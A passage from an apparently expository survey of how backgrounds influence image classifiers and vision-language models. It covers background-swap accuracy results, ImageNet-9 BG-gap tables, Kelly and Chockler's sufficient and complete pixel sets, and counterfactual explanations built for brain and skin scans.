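A classifier may label an aeroplane correctly when grey hides the background, yet still be influenced by what the background contains. For these classifiers, replacing the grey with a building would cut accuracy on aeroplanes by 50 percentage points. The dog results would give much better support for calling the background irrelevant. Part of the drop for aeroplanes may come from clutter, since an outline is harder to pick out against windows than against clouds, and part may come from the classifiers associating buildings with cars and buses, which were among the other possible answers.

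Li then looked for the hardest pairing, in which each object gets a different background and accuracy is lowest. Li chose the pairing using half of the 40 classifiers and measured its effect on the other half with new photographs, a proper check that the search for the best zoom lacked. Accuracy averaged 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest. To control for the effect of pasting itself, Li also pasted each object back onto its own background and excluded classifiers whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 in 800, which left 14 of the 20. Aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea caused most of the drop.

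Learning from pictures paired with text has not removed the influence of backgrounds. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports results on ImageNet-9 for three encoders trained this way, each with a simple classifier on top:

| Encoder | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 95.98% | 89.41% | 77.31% | 12.10 |
| SigLIP | 96.44% | 89.41% | 78.35% | 11.06 |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96% | 91.01% | 79.75% | 11.26 |

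The paper measures each drop relative to the original pictures, and LeVLJEPA has the smallest. SigLIP has a slightly smaller BG-gap, a measure that removes most of the effect of pasting. All three BG-gaps are close to those of the better networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine classes in 2020.

How a model is trained matters more than its age or size. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) finds that transformers with DINOv2 pretraining, which uses no labels, have a larger BG-gap than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. The paper's own model, iFAM, which applies hard masks to limit what the network can use, has a gap of 2.4 points.

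The background can influence a prediction more than the foreground when the foreground is hard to recognize. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested CLIP on single video frames in which a person doing one action appeared against the background of a different action. CLIP named the person's action in 4.32% of cases and the action that matched the background in 15.07%. A still frame often shows little of a movement, so this test favors the background.

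In models that answer questions about pictures, the background can help or hurt. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that LLaVA named 62% of objects correctly in full scenes and 71% with the background masked. LLaVA therefore doesn't need the background to name objects, but including it lowers accuracy by nine percentage points. In the same study, the background helped another model, InternVL. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds that removing the background helps such models when the object is clear, but that they can get hints from the background when the object is masked.

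### Sets that are both sufficient and necessary

The four-case table takes the division between object and background as given, while Kelly and Chockler let the classifier determine it. In their definitions, a set S passes the keep test if it gets the label by itself, and the remove test if the picture loses the label without S. A sufficient set must pass the keep test, a necessary set must pass the remove test, and a complete set must pass both. In each case, no strict subset may meet the same requirement.

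If S is a complete set, the picture belongs in the second row of the table, with S in place of the object. S need not follow the object's outline, so it may include background. A researcher has to compare S with the outline to find out whether it does.

To search for such a set, Kelly and Chockler restore the highest-ranked pixels to a blank copy of the picture and, at the same time, remove them from a full copy. The search stops when the classifier assigns the original label to the first copy but not the second, and the first copy's score reaches a chosen fraction of the original score.

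Their ladybug photograph shows what the remove test adds:

| Test | Label |
|---|---|
| Keep only a small sufficient set | Ladybug |
| Keep that set and a few more pixels | Eft |
| Keep only the complete set | Ladybug |
| Remove the complete set | Leaf beetle |

The remove test shows that the pixels outside the complete set are not enough for "ladybug". But the new label is another beetle, so the remaining pixels still seem to help the network identify the right kind of animal. Similarly, when Kelly and Chockler took a photograph of a colobus monkey and removed its complete set, which they associate with the muzzle, the network chose "guenon", another monkey.

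In the second row of the ladybug table, hiding the pixels changes the label, even though none of them belongs to the sufficient set. Kelly and Chockler prove that this cannot happen with a monotonic classifier, for which every sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. With real networks, hiding part of a background can change the label even when hiding all of it does not.

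Kelly and Chockler's definitions also allow another photograph as the baseline, which would turn the keep test into a background swap. They define a stricter kind of sufficient set that must keep the label under every baseline in a chosen collection. A fox that kept the label "fox" on snow, sand and a city street would pass a much harder test than one that kept it on black. In their experiments, however, they filled removed pixels only with zeros.

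### Counterfactuals built from these sets

A counterfactual explanation is an altered picture that gets a different label, preferably with as little change as possible. It avoids blanking, since most of the picture stays as it was. In their 2026 work on medical images, Kelly and colleagues build counterfactuals from sufficient or complete sets. They start with a scan that the classifier labels healthy:

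1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier labels diseased.
2. Look up its sufficient or complete set and list the pixel values in it.
3. Mark a small rectangle in the healthy scan, at the position of the abnormality in the other scan.
4. Move the pixels in the rectangle step by step towards the listed values, and run the classifier after each step.
5. If the label changes, smooth the edges of the altered area and stop. If the scan has changed too much without a new label, try a larger rectangle.

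They count a counterfactual as successful if the label changes and the picture stays within a set distance of the original. One distance they use is LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to people. With complete sets, the method succeeded for 85% of 560 brain scans at an LPIPS limit of 0.25, and for 67% of 277 skin photographs at a looser limit of 0.48. At small distances, it did better than two methods that generate new pictures. On the skin photographs, those methods succeeded more often once larger changes were allowed.

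The method copies brightness and colour values but not their arrangement, so the altered patch may not look like a tumour. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to learn what changes the classifier's prediction, not what a disease looks like. The results also depend on which diseased scans are available to copy from.

A user can choose where the rectangle goes, so this could test the background directly. If a small change to tissue far from any lesion changed the label from "healthy" to "diseased", it would show that the background influences the classifier, even if hiding the background completely had left the label unchanged. A failed search would be weaker evidence against such influence, because the search tries only values from one reference scan, in one place.
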